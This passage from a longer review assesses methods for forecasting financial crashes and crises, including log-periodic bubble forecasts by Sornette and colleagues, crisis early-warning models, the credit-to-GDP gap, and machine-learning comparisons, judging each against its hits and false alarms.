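| Brazilian share index | 27 October to 29 November 2009 | Growth stopped within the window; an 11 per cent fall came about two weeks after the outer window closed |
| Euro corporate bond index | 27 October 2009 to 16 January 2010 | Growth had already slowed in August and September, from 20 to 9.1 per cent a year |
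| Gold | 5 November 2009 to 25 February 2010 | A 13 per cent fall over 68 days began within the window |
| Cotton | 31 December 2009 to 16 March 2010 | A 12 per cent fall over 32 days began within the window, but the price rebounded strongly |

Sornette and colleagues counted Brazil and gold as successes. They concluded that the bond index had left its bubble just before they published, and called cotton a partial success or failure because their indicators still showed a bubble.

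The test was weak because the forecasts concerned a "change of regime", which could be a crash, a dip, a plateau or slower growth. After the forecast, the bond index never fell by more than 0.7 per cent. The falls in the other three are weaker evidence than they look, because a price that moves at random with no trend and a typical volatility of 20 per cent a year will drop 11 per cent or more from an earlier high in roughly seven out of ten six-month periods. The forecast windows were also wide. Gold's inner window covered 112 of the 176 days between the forecast and the end of the evaluation, and its outer window ran until September 2010, four months after the researchers had opened the file.

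Sornette and colleagues also had not decided beforehand what would count as success. They admitted that a precise definition would have been desirable, but left it to future work. They judged the results by the largest fall, the share of days with rising prices and a smoothed growth rate. They also applied a new "bubble index" developed during the experiment and reported that with it they would not have chosen the bond index, which may well be true but is a judgment made in hindsight.

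Gold shows how loose the idea of a regime is. On 3 May 2010 the researchers reported that gold was no longer in a bubble. In their second-round list, dated 12 May, they classed it as a bubble again, this time pricing it in Swiss francs instead of dollars.

That second round named seven assets. For cotton, gold and oil, the researchers diagnosed a bubble without giving an end date. For palladium, platinum, the Nasdaq share index and an index of US property companies, they also gave windows for its end, with inner ranges between mid-May and mid-August 2010. They posted the fingerprint on 31 May, when all four outer windows had already opened. In November they added the names and windows to the arXiv document, but put their analysis of the outcomes on the observatory's own website instead.

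The third round, in November 2010, was much larger, covering 27 assets and giving end windows for 25 of them. When the researchers opened it in May 2011, they gave each forecast what they called a "somewhat subjective" score of 1, 0 or −1. Of the 25 end windows, 15 scored 1, five scored 0 and three scored −1. The published table has no score for the other two, copper and sugar. The diagnosis of a bubble scored 1 for 24 of the 27 assets and 0 for the other three. One of those three, the Indian share index, scored 1 for its end window.

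The 15 successes out of 25 are closer to one independent success than to 15, because share indices, commodities and the Australian dollar all fell together. At least 20 of the 25 assets, including at least 13 of the 15 with the top score, had a major correction within three days of the last data point, 10 November. There was also almost no lead time, because the fingerprint went online on 12 November.

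The experiment's larger gap is that it recorded only warnings. The observatory scanned thousands of series and published the strongest cases, but it did not report how often the assets it left out also fell or flattened. The results therefore give a rough estimate of precision, based on a generous definition of a hit, and no false alarm rate.

### Shanghai, oil and the forecast that failed

The researchers also published several forecasts outside the experiment, and some of these are stronger evidence. The best is from 2009, when Sornette and others announced online on 10 July that the bubble in Shanghai shares would probably end between 17 and 27 July, with an outer window from 10 July to 10 August. On 29 July the market had its steepest drop since November 2008. It recovered, peaked on 4 August and lost 22 per cent over the month. The peak was outside the inner window but inside the outer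 one. The researchers had repeated the analysis on 15 July, without publishing it, and got an 80 per cent window that closed on 3 August, one day before the peak.

Jiang and colleagues also count the Shanghai crash of 2007 as a successful prediction. Two of them had concluded in early September that the bubble would end in early 2008, and Sornette told a hedge fund conference in Stockholm so on 18 October. Fund managers there replied that the Chinese government would not allow a crash before the Beijing Olympics. They were wrong, and Chinese shares listed in Hong Kong fell by 77 per cent within a year of their 2 November peak. The diagnosis of a bubble was right and valuable, but the Shanghai index had peaked on 16 October, two days before the talk and a few months earlier than forecast.

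The 2015 bubble in Shanghai shares tested the automated system. Prices began to climb steeply in mid-2014 and started to crash in June 2015. According to Sornette, Demos and colleagues, the observatory's public website showed the bubble in real time, and its June 2015 report also documented it. Most forecasters cannot point to a public warning of a major crash, but this is only one market, and the forecasters chose to write about it after the crash.

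For oil, Yan and colleagues report a window from 17 May to 14 July 2008, calculated from data up to late May. The price peaked on 3 July. The original analysis dates from June 2008, when part of the window had already passed.

The best-known failure involved a related pattern, the "antibubble", a decline with wobbles that grow further apart. In 2002 Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou forecast that US shares would keep falling in this pattern, but shares recovered. The economists Thomas Lux and J. Barkley Rosser took this as evidence against the whole approach. Jiang and colleagues replied that forecasting when a bubble ends is a different task from extending a decline, much as estimating a date of birth from a pregnancy differs from estimating a date of death from an adult's health. They also noted that the Federal Reserve had cut interest rates from 6.5 to 1 per cent and the dollar had weakened.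 As a result, they found, the forecast had been quite accurate for shares priced in euros or pounds, though they did not claim that this made it a success.

It is reasonable to score bubble and antibubble forecasts separately, as long as the separation applies to successes as well as failures. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014) Puzzles, Ising and Agent-Based models* (Sornette, 2014) lists as a success a January 1999 forecast by Sornette and a colleague that Japan's Nikkei index would rise 50 per cent by the end of the year. It rose more than 49 per cent. But that forecast also came from the antibubble method, so it cannot support the bubble method.

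### Backtests by outsiders

The original case for the model rested on past crashes. In *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance*, Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit found the pattern before eight crashes between 1929 and 1998. They knew of no major crash in the previous two decades that had followed a long bubble without showing the pattern. These findings don't show how often the pattern appeared and no crash followed.

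Brée and Joseph tested the claim on Hong Kong's Hang Seng index from 1970 to 2008. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 25 per cent within 60 weekdays of a peak that was the highest in 262 weekdays, which gave 11 crashes. In seven of them, the best-fitting curve had *m* and ω in the ranges that supporters regard as typical of a bubble. But supporters had chosen those ranges after looking at eight of the 11 crashes. Of the other three, only the 2007 crash had values within the ranges, and its fitted end date was right to the day.

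These are backtests on run-ups that Brée and Joseph knew had ended in a crash, so they give no false alarm rate. Brée and Joseph also cite a study by Graf von Bothmer and Meister that applied a stricter version of the model to three-year windows of the Dow Jones index. That version flagged only 65 of the 229 windows that were followed by a crash within a year, a hit rate of 28 per cent.

Yan and colleagues came closer to a full evaluation, but they predicted rebounds after steep declines instead of crashes. They fitted the formula to 11,662 windows of the S&P 500, used the data before 1975 to learn what fits near a rebound look like, and then applied the resulting rules to the years up to 2009. Each alarm lasted 40 days. They plotted the share of rebounds missed against the share of time under alarm, similar to an ROC curve, and the alarms did clearly better than chance. This is useful evidence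 that the fits carry some information, although the model's own developers ran the backtest.

### Can anyone tell the pattern from noise?

The predicted end date can depend on tiny differences in fit. For the 1980 crash in Hong Kong, Brée and Joseph found a curve with a typical error of 35.0 index points that put the end 52 days ahead. A second curve with an error of 35.6 put it 26 days ahead, and a third with an error of 37.0 put it three days ahead. The three curves fit the prices almost equally well, but an investor would act very differently on each. The error is also extremely sensitive to ω, so a computer search can easily miss the best value.

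The observatory responds by fitting many windows and publishing a range, which makes the uncertainty visible. But the windows overlap heavily, so 50 windows that agree are not 50 independent pieces of evidence.

Brée and Joseph also found that 18 of 30 published fits were inconsistent with the theory. A crash cannot have a negative probability, so the expected price must rise throughout a bubble, but these curves fell at some point. Sornette and Zhou later added a condition that rules out such fits.

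Another objection is that the wobbles may not exist. In *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, Feigenbaum examined daily changes in the S&P 500 before the crash of October 1987. The wobbles were not statistically significant in the data for 1980 to 1986, which leave out the last year of the run-up, although a forecaster would have wanted to see them by then.

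Chang and Feigenbaum went further in 2006 with a Bayesian test. They compared how probable the observed prices are under the log-periodic curve and under a random walk, in which each day's change is independent of the last. Liberatore wrote in *Financial LPPL Bubbles with Mean-Reverting Noise in the Frequency Domain* (2010) that the result fundamentally rejects the idea that the pattern underlies prices during a bubble. Brée and Joseph think the test's setup favoured the random walk. It judged the curve by each day's predicted change and ignored whether the price was already above or below the curve, so any tendency of the price to return to the curve did not count in the curve's favour.

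The pattern can therefore show through only if prices always return to the curve, so that daily noise cancels out instead of accumulating. Jiang and colleagues tested the deviations in the two Shanghai and Shenzhen bubbles and concluded that prices do return to the curve, in every window that passed the filters. Liberatore looked at several historical bubbles and found strong noise even in the slow price movements, where it should have cancelled out, and concluded that noise would hide the pattern even if it were there. The two results are compatible, because prices that follow a random walk will also seem to return to a flexible curve fitted to them.

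A good fit is weak evidence that the log-periodic pattern is present. *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (Jeevanige, Ashrafi and Sudharshan, 2026) tests the formula using simulated failures of communication networks. The formula explained 99.9 per cent of the variation when the pattern was genuine, but it also explained 100.0 per cent in a plain accelerating curve and 99.6 per cent in an S-shaped one, both smooth curves without wobbles. When the pattern was present, the method was very accurate, finding the end date to within about six time steps from 400 steps away.

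Their results also weaken one of the usual defences. Jiang and colleagues had checked the wobbles with a spectral test, which looks for regular cycles in what remains after subtracting the power law, and put the chance of a false positive from pure noise far below 1 in 100,000. But a false positive can also come from subtracting a power law from a smooth curve of a different shape. The S-curve of Jeevanige and colleagues produced a strong, apparently significant cycle in this way.

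Jeevanige and colleagues propose a stricter check that requires at least three complete wobbles and applies three tests of whether the wobbles improve the fit. It accepted all the simulated series with the pattern and rejected all those without it. But the check would be hard to pass early in a bubble, so a forecaster who used it would usually have to wait until the warning was nearly useless. With ω at 6.36, a 500-day window contains about four wobbles if it stops ten days before the bubble ends, but only 2.3 if it stops 60 days before.

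### Critical slowing down

If a crash is a tipping point, there may be simpler signs of it than a curve with seven parameters. One is critical slowing down, the sluggish recovery from disturbances that Helbing and Balietti proposed to look for. The basic model describes the deviation *x* from the normal level:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here ε is random noise, and *a* is the share of today's deviation that remains tomorrow. If *a* is 0.5, half of a disturbance is gone after one day. At 0.9 this takes almost seven days, and at 0.99 it takes 69. The correlation between one day's value and the next (the autocorrelation) equals *a*, so it rises as recovery slows. The variance equals the variance of the noise divided by 1 − *a*², so it rises as well. For these three values of *a*, it is 1.3, 5.3 and 50 times the noise variance. An analyst computes both in a moving window and watches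 for them to rise together.

This method is awkward to use on markets. Sornette's 2014 review lists the lack of correlation between successive returns as a well-established feature of financial prices. Price changes therefore mostly persist instead of fading, and *a* is close to 1 even in calm times, which leaves little room for a rise. Analysts can subtract a smoothed trend first, but then the result depends on how much they smooth. Sornette also notes that volatility is usually low before crises and gives a misleading picture of the risk, whereas slowing down would raise the variance.

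Even in the network simulations, where collapses came from overload spreading between nodes, the method detected only three of 12 collapses, on average 41 time steps ahead and without false alarms. The log-periodic model detected none. A machine-learning classifier detected all 12, about 334 steps ahead, but it was trained on many labelled collapses, and stock markets have had far too few crashes to train one this way.

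### Are AI shares in a bubble?

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, May 2026) sets out a framework for judging the current boom in artificial intelligence. It uses the log-periodic model alongside tools such as estimates of what companies are worth, statistical tests for explosive prices, measures of investor sentiment and calculations of whether spending on data centres will pay off. It also recommends a newer version of the log-periodic model that adds a measure of hype taken from text.

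They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". The chipmaker Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion, $75.2 billion of it from data centres, so real earnings supported its share price. They see more danger in privately held AI developers with very high valuations, application companies with thin profits and speculative data centre projects. They cite evidence that a sharp rise in an industry's shares makes a crash more likely but does not necessarily lower average returns, so selling at the first sign of a bubble can be expensive.

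Their conclusion shows two limits of curve fitting. The observatory defines a bubble by accelerating prices alone, which Yan and colleagues consider a major advantage because nobody has to work out what an asset is worth. But if a company's profits accelerate, its share price may accelerate with them, and that would count as a bubble too. The method also needs a long series of daily prices. Listed chipmakers have one, but private AI developers, where Wang and Chen see some of the clearest signs of a bubble, are valued only when they raise money.

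## Warning of banking and currency crises years ahead from debt and prices

Much of the lending that causes banks to fail has no market price, so central banks and the IMF look for warnings in slower data such as debt, incomes, foreign reserves and house prices. In a currency crisis, a currency falls steeply or the central bank loses much of its foreign reserves defending it. In a banking crisis, so many banks are in trouble at once that the government has to step in. Both often follow years of heavy borrowing, so most of these methods are designed to warn of a crisis within one to three years, not to predict its exact date.

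### Signals from single indicators

The economists Graciela Kaminsky, Saul Lizondo and Carmen Reinhart published the signals approach in 1998. It treats each indicator as either signalling a crisis or not. Berg and Pattillo (1999) rebuilt the method in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* to see whether it would have predicted the Asian crisis of 1997.

The economists first define a crisis. Each month, they combine the percentage fall in the currency and the percentage fall in reserves into an index, weighted so that the two vary equally. A crisis occurs when the index exceeds its average by more than three standard deviations. Because the index includes reserves, an attack that the central bank fights off can also count as a crisis.

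The economists then track 15 monthly indicators, including growth in exports, domestic credit and share prices. An indicator signals when it crosses its threshold, and the signal is good if a crisis follows within 24 months. The threshold is a percentile of each country's own history. If the percentile for credit growth is 80, the indicator signals whenever a country's credit growth is in the top fifth of its own record. For each indicator, the economists use the same percentile in every country and choose the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio (the false alarm rate divided by the hit rate).

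On data for 23 countries from 1970 to April 1995, the best indicator was the real exchange rate, which measures how expensive a country's goods have become compared with goods abroad. Its noise-to-signal ratio, which is lower for better indicators, was 0.25, and a signal from it raised the chance of a crisis by 29 percentage points. Growth in the money supply relative to reserves had a ratio of 0.39, and export growth had a ratio of 0.60. Share prices and bank deposits had ratios of about 1.6, meaning they signalled more often in quiet times than before crises.

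Because percentile thresholds are set from each country's own past, a country that has always been cautious will trigger warnings about as often over the years as one that has always been reckless.

Kaminsky later combined the signals into one number, weighting each by the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio. The real exchange rate gets a weight of 4 and exports about 1.7, so the total is about 5.7 when only these two are signalling. The estimated chance of a crisis is the share of past months with a similar total that were followed by a crisis within 24 months.

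### From signals to a probability

A threshold throws away information. An indicator just below the line counts the same as one far below it, and several indicators that all stop just short of their thresholds produce no warning at all. A logit model avoids this by multiplying each indicator by a weight, adding the results into a score *s*, and converting the score into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

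Suppose the score is −4, plus 0.1 for every percentage point by which a currency is overvalued, plus 0.03 for every percentage point of short-term foreign debt relative to reserves. A country with a fairly valued currency and short-term debt equal to half its reserves has a score of −2.5 and a crisis probability of 7.6 per cent. The probability rises to 18 per cent at 10 per cent overvaluation and to 38 per cent at 20 per cent. Each additional 10 points of overvaluation multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A computer chooses the weights that make the actual record of crises and quiet periods most probable.

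A logit needs a figure for every indicator in every period, whereas the signals approach can work with whatever a country publishes. A probit model is almost the same as a logit but uses a slightly different curve. In 1996 Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose fitted one to annual data on more than 100 developing countries. Using annual data allowed them to include the make-up of each country's foreign debt. Berg and Pattillo re-estimated the model on data up to 1996 and set the alarm at a 25 per cent probability of a crash. It correctly signalled 26 of the 60 currency crashes in the data it was fitted to, with 31 false alarms.

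### Three models and the Asian crisis

Berg and Pattillo tried to use only what a forecaster could have known just before the crisis. They estimated the signals model on data up to April 1995, because a forecaster in April 1997 could not yet know whether a crisis would follow later signals within 24 months. They then applied the model to May 1995 through December 1997.

Of the 460 monthly observations, 122 fell in the two years before a crisis. With the alarm set at 25 per cent, the model correctly flagged 31 of these and gave 52 false alarms. The hit rate was 25 per cent, the false alarm rate 15 per cent and the precision 37 per cent. When the model gave no alarm, a crisis still followed 24 per cent of the time. The warnings were better than guesswork by a statistically significant margin, but a government could hardly have relied on them. With the alarm set at 50 per cent, the model gave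 six alarms, five of them correct, and missed 117 of the 122 pre-crisis observations.

The model also ranked the 23 countries by risk for 1997. The Philippines came first and Brazil second, although neither had a crisis that year by the model's definition. Korea came fourth and Malaysia eighth. Thailand, where the Asian crisis began, was 16th, and Indonesia was 18th. Even so, the rankings explained 28 per cent of the variation in how badly countries suffered.

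The other two models did worse. Frankel and Rose's predictions had no significant relation to the actual depreciations. By their definition, no Asian country had a crash in 1997, because the devaluations came too late in the year to show up in annual figures. The third model, by Jeffrey Sachs, Aaron Tornell and Andrés Velasco, had explained 69 per cent of the differences between countries after Mexico's crisis of December 1994, but its best variant explained only 5 per cent in 1997.

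In 1998 Tornell published a slightly different version of that third model, which did predict the 1997 pattern from 1994 data. Berg and Pattillo concluded that small changes in a model's form can determine whether it succeeds, and that a model should therefore be tested on crises that happened after it was designed.

### Currency warnings in live use

The IMF began to follow several such models in 1999. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005), by IMF economists, reported mixed results. One of the two long-horizon models did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The evidence on the other was unclear, and the two private models, which had short horizons, generally did poorly.

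GAO's *International Financial Crises* (2003), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, was more critical of the IMF's models, concluding that they had a high false alarm rate. The IMF replied that the auditors had overstated the models' role, since from 2001 it had used them alongside the knowledge of its country experts in a quarterly assessment of emerging economies. GAO answered that the models and the IMF's growth forecasts were the only parts of the process mature enough to evaluate with numbers.

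The transcript of a forum held in Washington in November 2001, on the website of the IMF (2016), includes the live record of one private model. Peter Garber of Deutsche Bank described the bank's "Alarm Clock", which estimated each month the chance that any of 19 emerging-market currencies would lose at least 10 per cent in the following month. It went live in January 2000. Over 20 months it made 369 forecasts and gave 48 alarms, and six such falls occurred. Garber was unclear about the number of hits, but the two error rates he gave, 67 and 13 per cent, fit two hits, four misses and 46 false alarms. On that reading, a fall followed 4.2 per cent of alarms, compared with 1.6 per cent of all forecasts.

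The bank was content with this, because it had set its alarm level at a probability of about 2.1 per cent, which would have earned the most in past trading. Under the rule that one should warn above a probability of 1/(1 + *k*), that level implies that a missed fall is as bad as 47 false alarms. This can suit a trader, because if a currency drops by 6 per cent after an alarm, the alarm counts as false but whoever bet against the currency still makes money. Garber said that live profits were of the same order as in the backtest. A finance ministry that raises interest rates after every alarm has no such profits to offset the false ones.

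Kristin Forbes, then at the US Treasury, compared the Alarm Clock with models from Credit Suisse First Boston and Goldman Sachs for 16 countries between January and October 2001. No country ranked as the most vulnerable in all three models in any month. A country ranked in the most vulnerable quarter of all three only four times: Poland in February and March, Turkey in April and Argentina in July. Forbes found the Turkish case reassuring, but Turkey had already let its currency collapse in February. In May the scores of every pair of models were negatively correlated.

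The models' only shared result was that emerging markets were safer in October than in August, even though the attacks of 11 September had worsened the outlook for trade and growth. Forbes explained that many currencies had already fallen in those weeks, which made another fall less likely, and the models were built only to predict such falls. Argentina's risk score also dropped, but two months after the forum the country abandoned the peso's fixed link to the dollar and the peso crashed.

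Eduardo Borensztein, who led the IMF's work on these models, explained at the same forum why short horizons are harder. A model can identify that a country with few reserves and a lot of short-term debt is exposed to a run by investors, but it cannot predict when investors will change their minds. A one-month model has to get the timing right, while a two-year model only has to identify the exposure. The shorter horizon also lowers the base rate of crises, which was 27 per cent in Berg and Pattillo's test and under 2 per cent for the Alarm Clock.

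Borensztein defended the models as a check on analysts' prejudices. He said economists tended to regard Korea as a success story that could never get into trouble, while a mechanical reading of its figures would have shown that it was very vulnerable.

### The credit-to-GDP gap

The best-known indicator for banking crises measures how far private debt has risen above its long-term trend. The theory is that banks lend too freely in long booms and discover the bad loans afterwards. Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe proposed the indicator in 2002 at the Bank for International Settlements, whose members are central banks.

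The calculation starts by adding up all credit to households and companies outside the financial sector and dividing it by a year's national income. Because this ratio rises over decades as a country's financial system develops, the second step estimates a slow trend *τ* by minimising

$$\sum_t (y_t-\tau_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_t \bigl[(\tau_{t+1}-\tau_t)-(\tau_t-\tau_{t-1})\bigr]^2$$

where *y* is the ratio in each quarter. The first sum keeps the trend close to the data, and the second penalises changes in its slope. Economists who study ordinary business cycles usually set λ at 1,600. The BIS uses 400,000, which gives a trend that hardly bends. The trend is also one-sided: its value for, say, the spring of 2005 uses only data up to that date, and the BIS repeats the whole calculation for each later quarter.

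The gap is the ratio of credit to national income minus its trend. If the ratio is 150 per cent and the trend is 138, the gap is 12 percentage points. In *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, a 2018 BIS article, Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann put the best threshold at 9 points, so this country would trigger a warning. The warning counts as a hit if a crisis begins within the next three years.

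Britain's record shows how the choice of threshold affects false alarms and missed crises. The country had banking crises in 1991 and 2007, and the gap was above 9 at some point in the three years before each. It was also above 9 at other times, and those quarters count as false alarms. Raising the threshold removes some of them, but a threshold above 11.5 also misses the 2007 crisis, and the prediction rate drops to 50 per cent. Lowering it below 9 only adds false alarms. With two crises, the rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, so the BIS uses a sample of 30 crises to set a common threshold for all countries.

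Aldasoro and colleagues tested other indicators in the same way. They compared the debt service ratio, which is the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, with its average over the past 20 years. They measured cross-border claims, or lending from abroad, by their growth over three years relative to national income. The property price gap is how far inflation-adjusted house prices are from a slow-moving trend.

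| Indicator | AUC 1 quarter ahead | AUC 1 year ahead | AUC 2 years ahead | AUC 3 years ahead | Threshold | Crises called | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 9 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Debt service, all borrowers | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 1.8 | 68% | 0.22 |
| Debt service, households | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 1.4 | 68% | 0.19 |
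| Cross-border claims | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 34 | 72% | 0.27 |
| Property price gap | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 11 | At least 66% | – |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the credit gap is informative at every horizon. Debt service is slightly more informative than the credit gap just before a crisis. House prices are most useful about two years ahead. They usually rise more slowly or fall in the last year before a crisis, and an official could not tell at the time whether this was a welcome cooling or the start of the bust.

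The combined rule therefore gives a warning if a debt indicator is over its threshold and the property gap was above 11 at any time in the previous three years. With this extra condition, the credit gap needs a threshold of only 4, and its noise-to-signal ratio falls to 0.21. The ratio for the debt service of all borrowers falls to 0.12.

All of these figures come from backtests, with thresholds chosen after the crises. Of the 19 crises for which every debt indicator was available, 12 were part of the global crisis of 2008, so they are far from independent. Aldasoro and colleagues also mistakenly describe a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.2 as one false crisis call for every five correct ones, although quiet periods far outnumber crises. The same article puts the chance of a crisis after a warning at roughly 50 per cent, or about one false call for every correct one.

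In *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014) compared the gap with five other indicators in 26 countries. The gap was the best single indicator from five to two years before a crisis, but debt service did better closer to the crisis. When the paper came out, the gap already had an official role in Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital, which lets supervisors make banks hold an extra buffer in good times to absorb losses in bad ones. Its guidance suggests starting the buffer when the gap passes 2 percentage points and reaching the maximum at 10, but supervisors may depart from it.

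### The countries flagged in 2018

Aldasoro and colleagues published a table of current risks based on June 2017 data, which provides a rare forward test of the method. The table covered 25 economies and an average for central and eastern Europe, with an indicator marked red if it had crossed the threshold. Nine economies had at least one red mark. Canada, China and Hong Kong were red for both the credit gap and total debt service, with credit gaps of 30.7 in Hong Kong and 16.7 in China. Switzerland was red for the credit gap, Turkey for total debt service, Russia for total and household debt service, Korea and Thailand for household debt service, and Norway for cross-border claims.

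The three-year window closed in June 2020, a few months into the pandemic, and none of the nine had suffered a systemic banking crisis. Some had smaller troubles. Russia's central bank took over three large private banks in the second half of 2017, the Turkish lira lost more than a quarter of its value in 2018, and the Chinese authorities seized Baoshang Bank in 2019. All nine warnings were still false alarms by the article's own rules. If each had carried a 50 per cent chance of a crisis, and the nine had been independent, the chance of no crisis would have been 1 in 512. They were not independent, but 50 per cent still looks too high.

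No other economy in the table had a banking crisis by then either, so the test cannot measure the hit rate. The false alarm rate was nine out of 26, or 35 per cent, partly because one red mark out of four was enough to count as a warning. The credit gap alone flagged four of the 26, or 15 per cent, a little better than the 21 per cent implied by its backtest.

Aldasoro and colleagues had hedged their warnings, noting that regulators had tightened lending rules since earlier crises and that several emerging economies had built up large reserves. They also wrote that the gap often signals five to seven years early, which lowers its score even though the vulnerability is real. They may be right, and Switzerland did have to arrange the rescue of Credit Suisse in March 2023. But that bank's troubles came mainly from scandals and losses abroad, and a signal that gets credit for any banking trouble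 within seven years will seldom be counted as wrong.

The credit gap can also fail to give a warning in the early years of a boom that follows a large bust. In June 2017 the gap was −50.7 in Spain and −17.7 in Britain, because the boom before 2008 had pulled the slow trend upwards and credit had since shrunk. British credit would have had to rise by almost 27 points relative to its trend to trigger a warning.

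### How much the figures change afterwards

Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl, economists at the Federal Reserve, raised the best-known objection to the gap in 2011. They compared the American gap as officials would have calculated it at the time with the gap calculated later from the full series, and found revisions as large as the gap itself. Most of the revision came from changes in the estimated trend rather than corrections to the credit and income data. A trend is least certain at the end of a series, and a few more years of data can make an apparent boom look like part of the trend, or the reverse.

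Defenders of the gap can answer that the BIS never uses the later version. It tests the one-sided gap, including its errors at the end of the series, and that version has an AUC near 0.8. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis similarly argue that the gap should be judged by how well it signals banking stress, since nobody claims that its trend is the right level of credit. This answers the complaint about warnings, but a supervisor who has to explain to banks why they need more capital still has to rely on a measure of excess that may disappear when it is re-estimated with later data.

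Revisions to the data matter more for currency crises, where the models use many more series. In *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data*, Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues (2017) estimated a signals model and a logit on data from 1990 to 2009 for eight Latin American and European countries, then used them to predict crises in 2010 to 2014. Both models did worse with the figures available at the time than with the latest revised ones.

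The gap also sometimes moves against the business cycle, so a rule based on it might require more capital in a recession. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis found a correlation of −0.08 between the gap and economic growth across all countries and periods, and 0.02 when they excluded crisis years and periods when the gap was too small to trigger a buffer. The problem is slight on average, but they acknowledge that the gap would have triggered higher buffers in some past recessions, and that politicians would have resisted.

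### Who suffered in 2008?

The 2008 crisis hit many countries within a few months, so economists could study which countries suffered most without having to explain the timing. In 2009, Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel tested a wide range of suspected causes across 107 countries and could not link most of them to how badly countries were hit. They reasoned that if these causes could not explain who suffered in a crisis that had already happened, an early-warning system that also had to predict the date was unlikely to work.

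Bussière and Mulder (2010), in *In Defense of Early Warning Signals*, thought that Rose and Spiegel had asked too much of one measure, which combined economic output, share prices, credit ratings and the exchange rate. Each of these may have different causes. They looked only at pressure on the currency between September and December 2008, and took a formula they had published in 1999 without changing a single coefficient:

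$$\text{pressure} = -20.78 - 0.38\,R + 0.28\,D + 1.67\,C$$

*R* is the percentage change in the real exchange rate over the previous four years, negative if the currency has become more expensive. *D* is short-term debt as a percentage of reserves, and *C* is the current account deficit (how much more a country spends abroad than it earns there) as a percentage of national income. A country with a 20 per cent appreciation, short-term debt at 80 per cent of reserves and a deficit of 5 per cent gets −20.78 + 7.6 + 22.4 + 8.35, or 17.6.

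Across 21 emerging economies, the correlation between predicted and actual pressure was about 0.5. Predicted pressure was highest for Turkey, Brazil, Sri Lanka, Chile and Hungary, and all five were among the ten hardest hit. This is a better test than most in the field because the model was nearly ten years old and the crisis was of a new kind.

The result is also fragile. Russia had the second-highest pressure but the third-lowest prediction, and Poland had the highest pressure but ranked eighth in the predictions. Malaysia's prediction was −35.9, against an actual 8.6, because it had a current account surplus of over 17 per cent of national income. The average prediction was 2.5 and the average outcome 13.7, so the formula underestimated the crisis overall. Much of the correlation comes from Venezuela, which had very low pressure and a very low prediction. Without it, the correlation in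 the published figures drops from 0.48 to 0.34, which is no longer statistically significant for 20 countries.

Whether a warning was a false alarm depends on the definition of a crisis. Bussière and Mulder classed Hungary as a false alarm because its currency pressure was only the ninth highest, lower than predicted. But Hungary needed emergency loans from the IMF and the EU in October 2008, so an official who had acted on the warning would have been right.

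They also address a more basic objection, which they call the "impossibility theorem". If a model could predict crises reliably, governments would act on it and prevent them, and the predictions would turn out wrong. Bussière and Mulder reply that this assumes governments believe the model and are willing to act. In practice, governments believe it less as the last crisis recedes, reforms cost money now to prevent a harm that voters will never see, and elections tend to delay reforms. If the theorem did hold, there should be fewer crises, and the models should fail to predict those that remain. They did not test this but noted that emerging economies had built up reserves in the 2000s, which suggests that some governments had learned from the models.

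Bussière (2013), in a later version under the same title, argues that expert judgement is judged less harshly than models because hardly anyone records and scores it. This seems right. Bussière's point that the Frankel and Rose model classifies about 90 per cent of cases correctly is weaker, because never issuing a warning would do almost as well. Berg and Pattillo's main version of that model, with the alarm threshold at 50 per cent, classifies 88 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 87 per cent for never warning.

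### Machine learning against logit

The weights in a logit are fixed, so heavy borrowing adds the same amount to the score whether interest rates are high or low. Machine-learning methods drop this restriction. A random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, each built from a different random part of the data. Each tree is a chain of tests, such as whether credit has grown by more than a certain amount and, if so, whether short-term interest rates exceed long-term ones. This is in effect the signals approach with thresholds that depend on one another.

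Researchers disagree about whether machine learning improves these warnings. Johannes Beutel, Sophia List and Gregor von Schweinitz (2019) compared a logit with several machine-learning methods on advanced economies over 45 years. The machine-learning methods fitted past data very closely, but the logit did better whenever the researchers trained the models on the years up to a given date and predicted later years. The result held for other crisis definitions and sets of variables. The logit would have produced warnings for many countries before 2007.

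Kristina Bluwstein and colleagues at the Bank of England (2020), by contrast, found that machine learning mostly did better in data on 17 countries from 1870 to 2016. The strongest predictors were credit growth and the slope of the yield curve, the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates. A flat curve was most worrying when interest rates were low and credit was growing fast, a kind of combination that a plain logit doesn't capture.

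The longer history probably explains part of the disagreement, because flexible methods need many examples to tell a real combination of indicators from a coincidence. The tests also differ. Bluwstein and colleagues mostly used cross-validation, which trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, so a model tested on 1930 may have been trained on data from 2008. This measures whether crises resemble one another, but a forecaster has only past data. They also ran forward-looking tests, in which machine learning still mostly did better.

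The evidence for machine learning is stronger in predicting fiscal crises, in which a government can no longer pay its debts or finance itself normally. At the IMF, Hellwig (2021) found that the econometric models common in policy work could not beat a simple rule of thumb on new data. Random forests and similar methods were significantly more accurate, and improved further when they could choose from a larger set of variables. Public debt helped predict crises only to the extent that foreigners held it, and the quality of a country's government was also a useful predictor. Fiscal crises are more common than banking crises, and the sample includes many developing countries, so the models have more crises to learn from.

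### Single banks

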